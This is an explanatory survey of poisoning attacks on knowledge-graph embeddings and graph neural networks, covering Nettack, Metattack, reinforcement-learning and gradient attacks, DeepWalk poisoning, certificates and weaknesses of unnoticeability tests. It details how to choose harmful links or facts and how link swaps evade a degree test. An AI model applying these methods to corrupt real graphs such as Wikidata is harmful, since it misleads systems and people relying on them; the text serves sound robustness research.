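# Adversarial robustness of knowledge graphs and graph learning: poisoning attacks and defences

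## Knowledge graphs, graph neural networks and what an attacker can change

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities (people, places, products, diseases) and its links are named relations between them. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example (Albert Einstein, Profession, Scientist). Search engines, question-answering systems and recommender systems draw on such graphs. Many other networks have only one kind of link, such as citations between papers or friendships between people. Machine-learning models learn from both sorts of network, and their predictions depend on the links. Research on adversarial robustness studies how much an attacker can change those predictions by adding, deleting or altering a few links, and what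 a defender can do about it.

Even very large knowledge graphs have gaps. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), Bordes, Usunier and colleagues reported that Freebase, a graph of general facts, had around 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities, and they aimed to add the facts it lacked. In this task, called link prediction, a model receives an incomplete triple such as (Albert Einstein, Profession, ?) and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for the missing entity. In a network with one kind of link, link prediction also means predicting whether a link is missing between two nodes.

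### Scoring and ranking triples

A knowledge-graph embedding gives each entity and each relation a vector, typically of some tens or hundreds of numbers, and computes from three vectors how plausible a triple is. Two scoring functions recur throughout the literature on attacks. TransE, the model of Bordes and colleagues, treats a relation as a shift in space, so that the head's vector plus the relation's vector should land close to the tail's:

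$$f(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

The distance can be the sum of absolute differences (L1) or the ordinary Euclidean distance (L2). DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced, multiplies the three vectors component by component and adds up the products:

$$f(h,r,t) = \sum_i h_i\, r_i\, t_i$$

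Multiplication ignores order, so DistMult gives (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, capital of, Paris) the same score. *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this symmetry "clearly unrealistic". DistMult still ranks well on the standard tests and takes little compute to train.

A knowledge graph contains only facts that someone holds to be true, so training needs false ones to set against them. The usual trick is to take a true triple and replace its head or its tail with a random entity. Training then adjusts the vectors until the true triple beats the corrupted one by some margin γ. For TransE, with $d$ for the distance and a prime for the corrupted version, each pair adds this much to the loss:

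$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma + d(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r},\,\mathbf{t}) - d(\mathbf{h}'+\mathbf{r},\,\mathbf{t}')\big)$$

Suppose Paris has the vector (1, 0), "capital of" (−1, 1) and France (0, 1). Paris plus "capital of" gives (0, 1), so its distance from France is zero. If Peru is at (0.6, 0.8), its L1 distance from the same point is 0.8. With a margin of 1, the loss for the pair is still 0.2, and the next training step moves Peru further away. The procedure doesn't check whether training triples are true, so if an attacker adds (Paris, capital of, Peru) to the training set, the same arithmetic moves Peru closer.

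An entity has a single vector for all the triples in which it appears, so a planted triple about Paris also disturbs every other prediction about Paris. The effect is smaller when more genuine triples constrain the vector. In FB15k, the Freebase extract that Bordes and colleagues made for testing, 483,142 training triples cover 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, so an average entity appears in about 65 triples and an average relation in about 359. In their extract from WordNet, a dictionary database, an average entity appears in only 7 triples and an average relation in nearly 7,900. Zhang and colleagues aimed their attacks at entities because a few changes can shift an entity's vector but barely move a relation's.

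To test a trained model, researchers hide some true triples, remove the head or the tail of each, let the model rank all candidates and note the rank of the correct answer. Other true answers can push the correct one down through no fault of the model, so Bordes and colleagues proposed a "filtered" ranking that first removes every other triple already in the data. Two summaries of the ranks are standard. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank, and Hits@10 is the share of correct answers in the top ten. Take three test questions with ranks 1, 4 and 20:

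$$\text{MRR} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{20}\right) \approx 0.433 \qquad \text{Hits@10} = \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 67\%$$

MRR and Hits@10 can respond very differently to the same attack. An attack that moves the first answer from rank 1 to rank 2 cuts MRR to 0.267 but leaves Hits@10 unchanged. Moving the third answer from rank 20 to rank 200 barely changes either measure.

Both numbers depend on how a model is trained as well as on its scoring function. Bordes and colleagues reported a Hits@10 of 47.1% for TransE on FB15k. Yang and colleagues got 53.9% from their own version, and attributed the difference mainly to the choice of optimiser. Their DistMult reached 57.7%. The 6.8-point gap between the two TransE results is larger than the 3.8-point gap between Yang and colleagues' TransE and DistMult, so a drop of a few points under attack can be smaller than the effect of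 a change in training.

### Classifying nodes from their neighbours

In networks with one kind of link the standard task is node classification: given the class of a few nodes, infer the class of the rest. The test case that appears almost everywhere is Cora, a network of 2,708 papers with 5,429 citation links, in which each paper has a list of the words it contains and belongs to one of seven topics. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of the total. Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, became the standard victim of later attacks. It is a graph neural network, which computes each node's output from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. One layer of it is

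$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that its own features are included. $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. $H^{(l)}$ has one row of features per node (at the start, the words of each paper), $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, and σ is a non-linear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Each layer mixes every node's features with its neighbours', multiplies the result by the weights and applies σ. Kipf and Welling used two layers, so a paper's predicted topic depends on papers up to two citations away.

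The matrix $\hat{A}$ sets the weight of each neighbour. Two linked nodes with $d_i$ and $d_j$ links get the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. A paper with three citations has $d = 4$, counting its link to itself, and gives its own words a weight of 1/4. If an attacker links it to another paper with three citations, both then have $d = 5$, the new neighbour's words get a weight of 1/5, and the weight of the paper's own words drops to 1/5 as well. An added link would have little effect on a paper with a hundred links, so low-degree nodes are easier to attack.

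In the second layer, the new link carries features one step further. It also raises the link counts of both end nodes, which changes the weight of all their other links. In a two-layer GCN, the output of any node within two steps of either end can therefore change. If the model then trains on the altered graph, the weights $W$, which all nodes share, also change. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, attribute both the strength and the weakness of graph learning to the dependence between examples, which most machine learning assumes are independent. This dependence lets an attacker change a node's predicted class without altering its features or its own links.

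Mixing neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. The homophily ratio is the fraction of links whose two ends share a class. It would be about 0.14 if links were placed at random among seven equally large classes, and citation networks have much higher ratios. Networks of romantic relationships and predator-prey networks mostly show the opposite, heterophily.

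Attackers can also use homophily to choose which links to change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* that on a homophilous graph, a single change hurts the prediction for a target node only if it adds a link to a node of another class or removes a link to a node of the same class. Changing the target's own links also does more harm than changing links further away. The proof assumes a two-layer network without the non-linear step, equal numbers of links around the target, and a model that is already trained, but experiments on real graphs showed the same pattern. Defenders can look for this pattern, though not every link between unlike nodes does damage, and on heterophilous graphs the direction of the harmful change depends on how many links the nodes have.

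### Who can write to the graph

Knowledge graphs get their entries from open editing and from software that extracts facts from text, and outsiders can influence both. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that Freebase accepted contributions from individual users. Wikidata, the graph behind many of Wikipedia's information boxes, accepts edits without registration and held 1.65 billion statements in early 2025. Its volunteers have long had to deal with vandalism. In TechRadar's *Wikidata's next leap*, a product manager at Wikimedia Deutschland describes how a single edit, say to the name of a firm's chief executive, spreads to all linking pages. The article presents this as a guarantee of consistency, but a false edit would spread in the same way.

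When software extracts a knowledge graph from text, an attacker does not need access to the graph and can instead publish a text for the software to process. This applies to GraphRAG, in which a language model answers questions using a graph extracted from documents.

In other settings, the attacker can change less of the graph. A member of a social network can add or drop their own friendships, but not a friendship between two strangers. Much of the work on graph neural networks nevertheless assumes that the attacker can change any link. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) objects that altering existing links requires permission to modify them, and that large alterations may set off alarms. Attacks that add new nodes, the equivalent of opening fake accounts, require less access.

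### The threat model

A claim that a model is vulnerable, or safe, means little without a description of the attacker. The description has four parts.

A poisoning attack changes the data before training, while an evasion attack changes the input to a model that is already trained. Evasion hardly arises for plain knowledge-graph embeddings, since a query consists of an entity and a relation whose vectors are already fixed. Both attacks are possible on graph neural networks, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same altered graphs. Seven attacks could each change one link to mislead a GCN about chosen papers in Cora, all of which the GCN had classified correctly. Without retraining, the attacks succeeded on 13% to 32% of the targets. After the model was retrained on the altered graph, the range was 15% to 33%, and all seven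 attacks did somewhat better.

An attacker may be allowed to change links, node features, whole nodes or triples, and the budget limits the number of changes. To keep an attack unnoticeable, Zügner and Günnemann also require that no node lose its last link and that the distribution of link counts across the graph shift only marginally. Papers count budgets differently, so the budgets can differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues count changes per targeted fact, while Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, in *When Confidence Turns Against You* (2026), alter 2%, 4% or 6% of all training triples. In a training set as large as that of FB15k, 2% would be some 9,700 triples.

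NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, black-box attacks assume little or none beyond perhaps the ability to send queries, and grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they represent the worst case. They include adaptive attackers, who know which defence is in place and design their attacks around it.

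In the graph literature, a grey-box attacker usually sees the graph, the features and some labels but not the model, and trains a stand-in model, called a surrogate, to plan the attack. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) defends this as realistic for citation networks, where links, texts and topics are public and only the model is proprietary. The terminology is loose, however. Ngo and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who lacks both the model's parameters and the labels, while Memariani and colleagues use it for one who has the entire training graph and nothing else. The attacker in Memariani and colleagues' own work also needs plausibility scores from the model, which a public prediction service might return, and the right to edit a graph that its owner regularly uses for retraining.

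Finally, attacks differ in their goal. A targeted attack changes chosen predictions, such as one person's credit class or one fact about one company. An untargeted attack lowers overall performance. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other, because an attack can push a single fact far down the ranking without changing the average MRR.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Poisoning is harder to plan than evasion because the attacker has to anticipate the training. Zügner and Günnemann write it as one optimisation inside another. With the sign turned so that the attacker maximises harm, it reads

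$$\max_{\hat{G}\,\in\,\Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big)$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of altered graphs that the budget and other conditions permit. At the inner level, the defender, unaware of the attack, trains the model $f$ on the altered graph $\hat{G}$ to obtain the parameters $\theta^*$. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the $\hat{G}$ in $\Phi(G)$ that makes the trained model perform worst. An evasion attack has no inner level, because the parameters stay fixed at the values learned from the clean graph.

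How harm is measured depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues measure the fall in the plausibility of one target triple after a fixed number of additions and deletions, while Memariani and colleagues measure the fall in MRR on the test triples. Zügner and Günnemann aim to have as many unlabelled nodes as possible misclassified. Because the attacker doesn't know the true classes of these nodes, they instead maximise the error on the labelled nodes, or have a model predict the missing labels and maximise the error against those predictions.

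Nobody solves this problem exactly. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, and the attacker can change any pair by adding a missing link or deleting an existing one. Two changes already allow about 6.7 trillion combinations, and the attacker would have to retrain the model to know the true effect of any of them. The attacker also cannot simply follow a gradient in small steps, as with the pixels of an image, because a link either exists or does not. Every practical attack is therefore an approximation, and the damage it achieves is a lower bound on what a better attacker could do with the same budget.

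### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Defences are hard to judge for the same reason. An eleventh attack may still break a defended model that withstands ten. NIST describes a history of defences that their inventors tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget and threat model can change a given prediction. It covers every graph in $\Phi(G)$, including those that no known attack would find.

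A certificate applies only to the types of change covered by its proof, so a proof about deleted links doesn't protect against fake nodes. A certified prediction can also be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both correct and certified for a given attack budget. Some methods used to obtain certificates also lower accuracy on clean data. Poisoning is again harder to defend against than evasion, because the proof has to hold for every model that training could produce from any graph the attacker is allowed to create. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that most certified defences for graph neural networks dealt with evasion, and that the few for poisoning allowed the attacker only one type of change.

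## The first attacks on graph neural networks, 2018–2019

In May and June 2018, two groups published attacks on graph neural networks. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, changed the predicted class of chosen nodes by altering links and features. Dai, Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, trained a second network to choose which links to change. By June 2019, three more attacks had appeared: one on a model's overall accuracy, one that treats links as continuous quantities, and one on embeddings learned from random walks. The five attacks differ mainly in the shortcut they use to find harmful changes to links.

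### How many links it takes

A stripped-down model gives an idea of the number of changes an attacker needs. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, each node's only feature is its class, and the model averages a node with its neighbours and predicts the sign. A node of class +1 has $d$ neighbours, all of class +1. If an attacker links it to $k$ nodes of class −1, the average becomes

$$\frac{d+1-k}{d+1+k}$$

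The sign flips only when $k$ exceeds $d+1$. A node with 2 links therefore needs 4 new ones, and a node with 20 links needs 22. Deleting genuine links doesn't reduce the number of changes needed, because each deletion lowers the numerator by 1, as an addition does. With five changes, an attacker can flip any such node with up to three links, but none with more.

Real nodes are often easier to flip, since some of their neighbours already belong to another class. If 8 of the 20 neighbours are of class −1, 6 new links are enough. In a GCN, neighbours with few links carry more weight, so the attacker can also choose those. Suppose a node has two genuine neighbours with 8 links each, and the attacker connects it to two nodes of the other class that had one link each. Up to a common factor, the node's own feature has a weight of 0.45, its genuine neighbours 0.33 each and the new ones 0.58 each.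 The node and its genuine neighbours total 1.11 and the new neighbours 1.15, so two links are enough to flip the node in a single GCN layer, while plain averaging would require four.

### Nettack: one target at a time

The attack of Zügner and colleagues, known as Nettack, starts from a surrogate: a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $X$ holds the node features. The attacker trains $W$ once on the clean graph and then keeps it fixed. For a target node $v$ of class $c_{\text{old}}$, the quantity to maximise is the lead of the best wrong class:

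$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

When $\mathcal{L}$ is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target. The attacker computes what $\mathcal{L}$ would be after each single change to a link or a feature, excluding changes that fail a test on node degrees (numbers of links) or on features. The attacker makes the change that gives the highest value and repeats the search on the altered graph until the budget runs out. In the poisoning version, the victim then trains on the final graph.

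This search is computationally feasible because the surrogate has no non-linear step, which let Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each affected entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time. The attacker can therefore compute the exact effect of every candidate on the surrogate. Gradients are a poor substitute. When Zügner and colleagues compared them with the true effects of flipping a link, even the signs sometimes disagreed. The greedy search can still miss links that do harm only in combination.

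Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers and 7,981 links) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links), and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. For each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the highest confidence, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two, the same number of changes that flips the node in the averaging example. They scaled it with degree because they had observed that high-degree nodes are harder to attack.

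After retraining on the altered graph, a GCN classified 1% of the Cora-ML targets correctly, down from 90%. The share fell from 88% to 2% in Citeseer and from 93% to 6% in PolBlogs. Links to random nodes of other classes did far less damage in Cora-ML, where 61% of the targets were still classified correctly, than in PolBlogs, where 36% were. One likely reason is that PolBlogs has only two classes, whereas random links in Cora-ML spread their influence over six wrong classes. The changes also reduced the accuracy of models other than the GCN. DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and ignores features, fell from 82% to 2% accuracy on the Cora-ML targets.

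These figures are for attacks that alter the target itself. Zügner and colleagues also tried an indirect attack, in which the attacker controls five of the target's neighbours but not the target. It left 67% of the Cora-ML targets and 86% of the PolBlogs targets correctly classified. The indirect attack required knowledge of about 75% of the graph to succeed, while the direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10%.

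Accuracy fell from 88% to 0.3% for targets with at most 5 links, and from 100% to 5% for those with 100 or more. These drops are not directly comparable, because targets with more links received larger budgets, with 102 changes allowed for a node with 100 links. Ngo and colleagues add that Nettack's way of choosing targets, which most later studies copied, may underrepresent high-degree nodes and so inflate success rates.

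### Learning to attack from a model's answers

Nettack needs the labels and features to train its surrogate model. Dai and colleagues instead studied an attacker who sees only the classes a model predicts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program adds or deletes a link, and at the end it receives a reward of +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't.

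The program learns a function that estimates the final reward for each possible move. Scoring every pair of nodes would be too slow, so it first chooses the most promising node for one end of a link and then its best partner for the other. In Cora this reduces some 7.3 million scores per move to about 5,400. The scoring function is a graph neural network, and the program uses the same function for all targets. Once trained, it can propose changes for new targets without querying the model.

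Dai and colleagues attacked models that were already trained. For node classification, they let the attacker delete one link within two steps of the target. This left few enough options to try every deletion, so they could compare their learned attack, RL-S2V, with the best possible one. Their fourth dataset, Finance, was a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes. The GCN had to identify abnormal transactions.

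| GCN accuracy (%) | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Best possible deletion | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

The learned attack used only predicted classes and came within one percentage point of the optimum in every case. On new Cora targets, without any queries, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half the drop that the best deletions would have caused. Two deletions per target could have lowered accuracy to 60% or less, but Dai and colleagues did not allow them, partly because they might change a node's true class.

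To avoid that problem, they also built a task with a known answer, which was to count the connected components, from one to three, in each of 15,000 random graphs. Any change that altered the true count was invalid. High accuracy on clean graphs was a poor indicator of robustness. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the attack cut the accuracy of a model with five rounds of message passing from 97.9% to 49.5%. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, it cut the accuracy of a five-round model only from 99.1% to 91.3%, but that of a two-round model from 93.2% to 42.9%.

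Later work built on this approach. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that one group adapted it to inject new nodes, and that another attack, ReWatt, outperformed it by rewiring links, partly because ReWatt balanced additions and removals better.

### Metattack: poisoning the training

Neither of these attacks aims at a model's overall accuracy, and Nettack doesn't take retraining into account when it chooses its changes. Zügner and Günnemann addressed both points with the attack now known as Metattack. They treat the adjacency matrix $A$ as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate, and compute how the error after training would respond to a small change in each entry. If $\theta_T$ stands for the surrogate's weights after $T$ training steps and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error the attacker wants to raise, the derivative for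 a pair of nodes $u$ and $v$ has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da_{uv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{uv}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial a_{uv}}$$

The first part is the link's effect on a trained model. The second is its effect through the weights, which requires tracing the derivative back through every training step. The attacker multiplies the result by $1-2a_{uv}$, which reverses the sign for existing links because they can only be deleted. The attacker then adds or deletes the link between the highest-scoring pair that meets the constraints, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and recomputes all the scores. With 100 training steps per round and a budget of 5% of the links in Cora-ML, or about 400 changes, the attack takes some 40,000 training steps.

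Zügner and Günnemann used the same three datasets as Nettack, with 10% of the nodes labelled, and changed 5% of the links. They compared Metattack with DICE, which deletes random links within classes and adds random links between classes. Unlike Metattack, DICE has access to the true class of every node.

| Nodes misclassified by a GCN (%) | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
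| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First part of the derivative only | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

Without the second part of the derivative, the attack has almost no effect on the citation networks. In Citeseer, the full attack made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that used only the words of each paper, so using the links had become worse than ignoring them. The effect depends strongly on how many links the attack changes. Changing 1% of the links in Cora-ML raised the error to only 17.0%, whereas changing 10% raised it to 34.5%.

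Zügner and Günnemann also found that the damage lay in the trained weights. They changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, trained weights on the clean and poisoned graphs, and tested each set of weights on both graphs. Weights trained on the clean graph performed almost as well on the poisoned graph as on the clean one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. Removing the planted links after training would therefore do little to restore accuracy.

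About 81% of the changes were additions, and most of those (71% of all changes) joined nodes of different classes, as the averaging example suggests. But DICE only adds links between classes and removes links within them, and it still does much less damage. Zügner and Günnemann left open what else makes the chosen links so destructive. The attack also has to store a score for every pair of nodes, which limited it to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics processor.

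### Treating links as probabilities

Metattack uses gradients but changes links one at a time and never revisits a choice. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead optimises all changes together. It gives each pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means changing whether they are linked and 0 means making no change, and limits the sum of these numbers to the budget. Intermediate values don't correspond to a real graph, but they let the attacker follow the gradient in small steps.

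After each step, some numbers may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, or their sum may exceed the budget. The attacker then subtracts the same amount from every number and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Suppose the budget is one change and a step has produced the values 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 for three pairs. Subtracting 0.45 gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1. When the optimisation ends, the attacker treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 sets of actual changes and keeps the most harmful set that respects the budget. This method is called the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. A later attack, PR-BCD, adapted it to large graphs.

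PGD needs the weights of a fixed model. To attack a model that is retrained, Xu and colleagues alternated between 20 training steps on the weights and one attack step on the links. Unlike Metattack, this min-max version does not differentiate through earlier training steps.

Xu and colleagues changed 5% of the links in Cora and Citeseer. Against a fixed GCN, PGD raised the error in Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack reached 25.2%, and Metattack, which was designed for models that retrain, reached 22.7%. With retraining, the min-max attack and Metattack performed about equally, with errors of 30.8% and 29.6% in Cora and 39.6% and 39.7% in Citeseer. Xu and colleagues warned that the retrained weights might be poor anyway, in which case part of the error would not be due to the attack. The relaxation used by PGD and the min-max attack was clearly better for evasion, but the results show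 no such advantage for poisoning.

### Poisoning embeddings learned from random walks

DeepWalk gives each node a vector without using any labels. It sends random walkers across the graph and places nodes that often appear close together on a walk near each other in the vector space. An attacker can't take a gradient through the random walks, and there is no class label whose error could guide the attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, avoided both problems by means of an earlier result: under certain assumptions, DeepWalk amounts to compressing a matrix that records how much more often two nodes appear together than chance would predict. If the vectors have $K$ numbers each, the compression keeps the $K$ largest singular values $\sigma_p$ of the matrix and discards the others. The discarded ones determine the loss:

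$$\mathcal{L} = \sqrt{\sum_{p>K} \sigma_p^2}$$

This removes the inner level of the poisoning problem, because the attacker can compute the loss after training without training anything. Recomputing the singular values for every candidate link would still be slow, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate them from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the graph, defined by $Au = \lambda Du$ with $D$ the matrix of degrees. Changing the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ shifts each eigenvalue by approximately

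$$\Delta\lambda = \pm\big(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big)$$

with a plus sign for an addition and a minus sign for a deletion. The attacker computes the eigenvectors once, scores every candidate with this formula and makes the changes with the highest estimated loss. For deletions the candidates are all existing links except one protected link per node, and for additions 20,000 random pairs. In Cora-ML, the estimated losses had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.11 for estimates from a gradient method.

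Adding 6% more links to PolBlogs reduced classification quality by more than 23%. Bojchevski and Günnemann also tested attacks on single nodes, targeting every node in Cora-ML with a budget of its degree plus three changes. The attack succeeded on 77.9% of the nodes, compared with 33.6% for random changes. Low-degree nodes were again easier to misclassify, even though their budgets were smaller. Deleting 500 links chosen to harm DeepWalk also lowered a GCN's classification score, by 2.3% in Cora-ML and by 8.6% in Citeseer, where 500 links are a much larger share of the total. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018), a parallel study that used link prediction as its task, also found that such changes transfer between embedding methods.

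### What "unnoticeable" meant

A change to an image is unnoticeable if people can't see it. Nobody can check a graph with thousands of nodes by eye, so each group needed another criterion. Xu and colleagues limited only the number of changes. Dai and colleagues also required the changes to be close to the target, because a friendship between people with no friends in common looks suspicious. Zügner and colleagues thought limiting the number of changes was not enough and added statistical tests. Metattack reused their test on node degrees.

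In many networks the number of nodes with $x$ links falls off roughly as a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$. The degree test asks whether a single exponent $\alpha$ fits both the original and the altered graph, or whether each needs its own. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of the best fit, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\big(\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{combined}}\big)$$

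A change is admissible only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. Bessi (2015) designed the test, in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, to assess whether two samples come from the same power law. For two independent samples from one power law, $\Lambda$ would exceed 0.004 about 95% of the time. The threshold is less strict for an altered graph, which is not independent of the original. The two graphs share most of their degrees, which keeps $\Lambda$ small.

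The test also misses much of what the attacks do. It uses the whole degree distribution, so increasing a target's links from 2 to 6 barely changes the result among thousands of nodes, although the target's owner might well notice. It ignores nodes below a minimum degree, and it ignores which nodes a link joins. An attacker who replaces the links a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b leaves every degree unchanged and $\Lambda$ at exactly zero. Any number of such swaps would pass, even if each replaced two links within classes with two links between classes. The test also requires the original graph, so a defender who has only the poisoned version can't use it.

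The test on features came closer to measuring what a human reader would notice. The attacker could add a word to a paper only if that word had often appeared with the paper's existing words elsewhere in the network. Without this rule, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks; with it, Nettack added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

Later studies looked for traces that a degree test misses. *Structack* (2021) also compared clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. *Disttack* (2024) reported that Metattack significantly shifts the distribution of homophily across nodes. Zügner and Günnemann had found no clear distinction between planted and original links in degree, path length or centrality (how many shortest paths use a link), but *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*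 (2024) found higher average centrality among the changed links. The two findings are compatible, since averages can differ even when the distributions overlap too much to identify individual links.

Zügner and Günnemann observed that the degree constraint barely weakened Metattack and concluded that attackers should always respect it. The same observation suggests that the constraint excludes few harmful attacks. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes that a good measure of noticeability should force an attacker who wants to stay hidden to do less damage. The existing measures it tested failed this requirement because attacks adapted to each one greatly lowered their noticeability scores while keeping most of their effect.

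## Adding and deleting facts to mislead knowledge-graph embeddings, 2019–2021

Attacks on graph neural networks search a table with one entry for each pair of nodes. A knowledge graph needs one such table per relation. FB15k's tables have about 300 billion entries in total, compared with 3.7 million pairs in Cora, so computing a derivative for every entry, as Metattack does, is infeasible. Scoring functions also differ between models. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack works because DeepWalk is roughly equivalent to factorizing a matrix, and Zhang and colleagues point out that many knowledge-graph embeddings may not be expressible in this way.

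*Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) describes a further obstacle. A GCN's formula contains the adjacency matrix, so an attacker can differentiate the output with respect to a link. A knowledge-graph embedding instead looks up each entity's vector in a list, and facts affect the vectors only through training, so the attacker has to assess candidate facts one at a time. This is manageable for deletions, because only existing facts can be deleted. An added fact, however, can join the target's head or tail to any entity by any relation. In FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without pairs of inverse relations such as "owns" and "is owned by", that gives 3.4 million candidates at each end of a target. The attacker needs a quick way to estimate a candidate's effect after retraining and, for additions, a way to avoid making that estimate millions of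 times.

### Shifting an entity's vector

Zhang and colleagues start from the target's score $f(h,r,t)$ and pick one of its two entities, say the head. The score falls fastest if the head's vector moves against the gradient, so the desired shift, with step size $\epsilon_h$, is

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^* = -\epsilon_h\, \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r},\mathbf{t})}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

A TransE-like score is $-\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert^2$. If h = (0, 0), r = (1, 0) and t = (1.5, 0), then h + r is 0.5 away from t and the score is −0.25. The gradient with respect to h is (1, 0), so a step of size 0.5 against it moves the head h to (−0.5, 0). The distance then grows to 1 and the score falls to −1.

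The attacker can't move the vector directly and has to find facts that will move it during training. Each possible change gets a benefit score. For adding a fact with relation $r'$ and tail $t'$, and for deleting one, the scores are

$$\eta^{+} = \lambda_2 f(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*,\mathbf{r}',\mathbf{t}') - \lambda_3 f(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r}',\mathbf{t}')$$

$$\eta^{-} = f(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r}',\mathbf{t}') - \lambda_1 f(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*,\mathbf{r}',\mathbf{t}')$$

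where the λs are weights. A useful addition fits the head better after the shift than before, so training on it pulls the head along. A useful deletion removes a fact that holds the head where it is. In the example, set all weights to 1 and let a second relation have the vector (0, 1). Adding a fact with that relation and a tail at (−0.5, 1) has a benefit of 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. With a tail at (0.5, 1) the benefit is −1 − (−0.25) = −0.75, because training on that fact would pull the head the wrong way. If the graph already contains the second fact, deleting it has a benefit of 0.75.

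The attacker makes the highest-scoring changes, up to the budget, without recomputing the scores after each one. For additions, Zhang and colleagues score only a random sample of the candidates.

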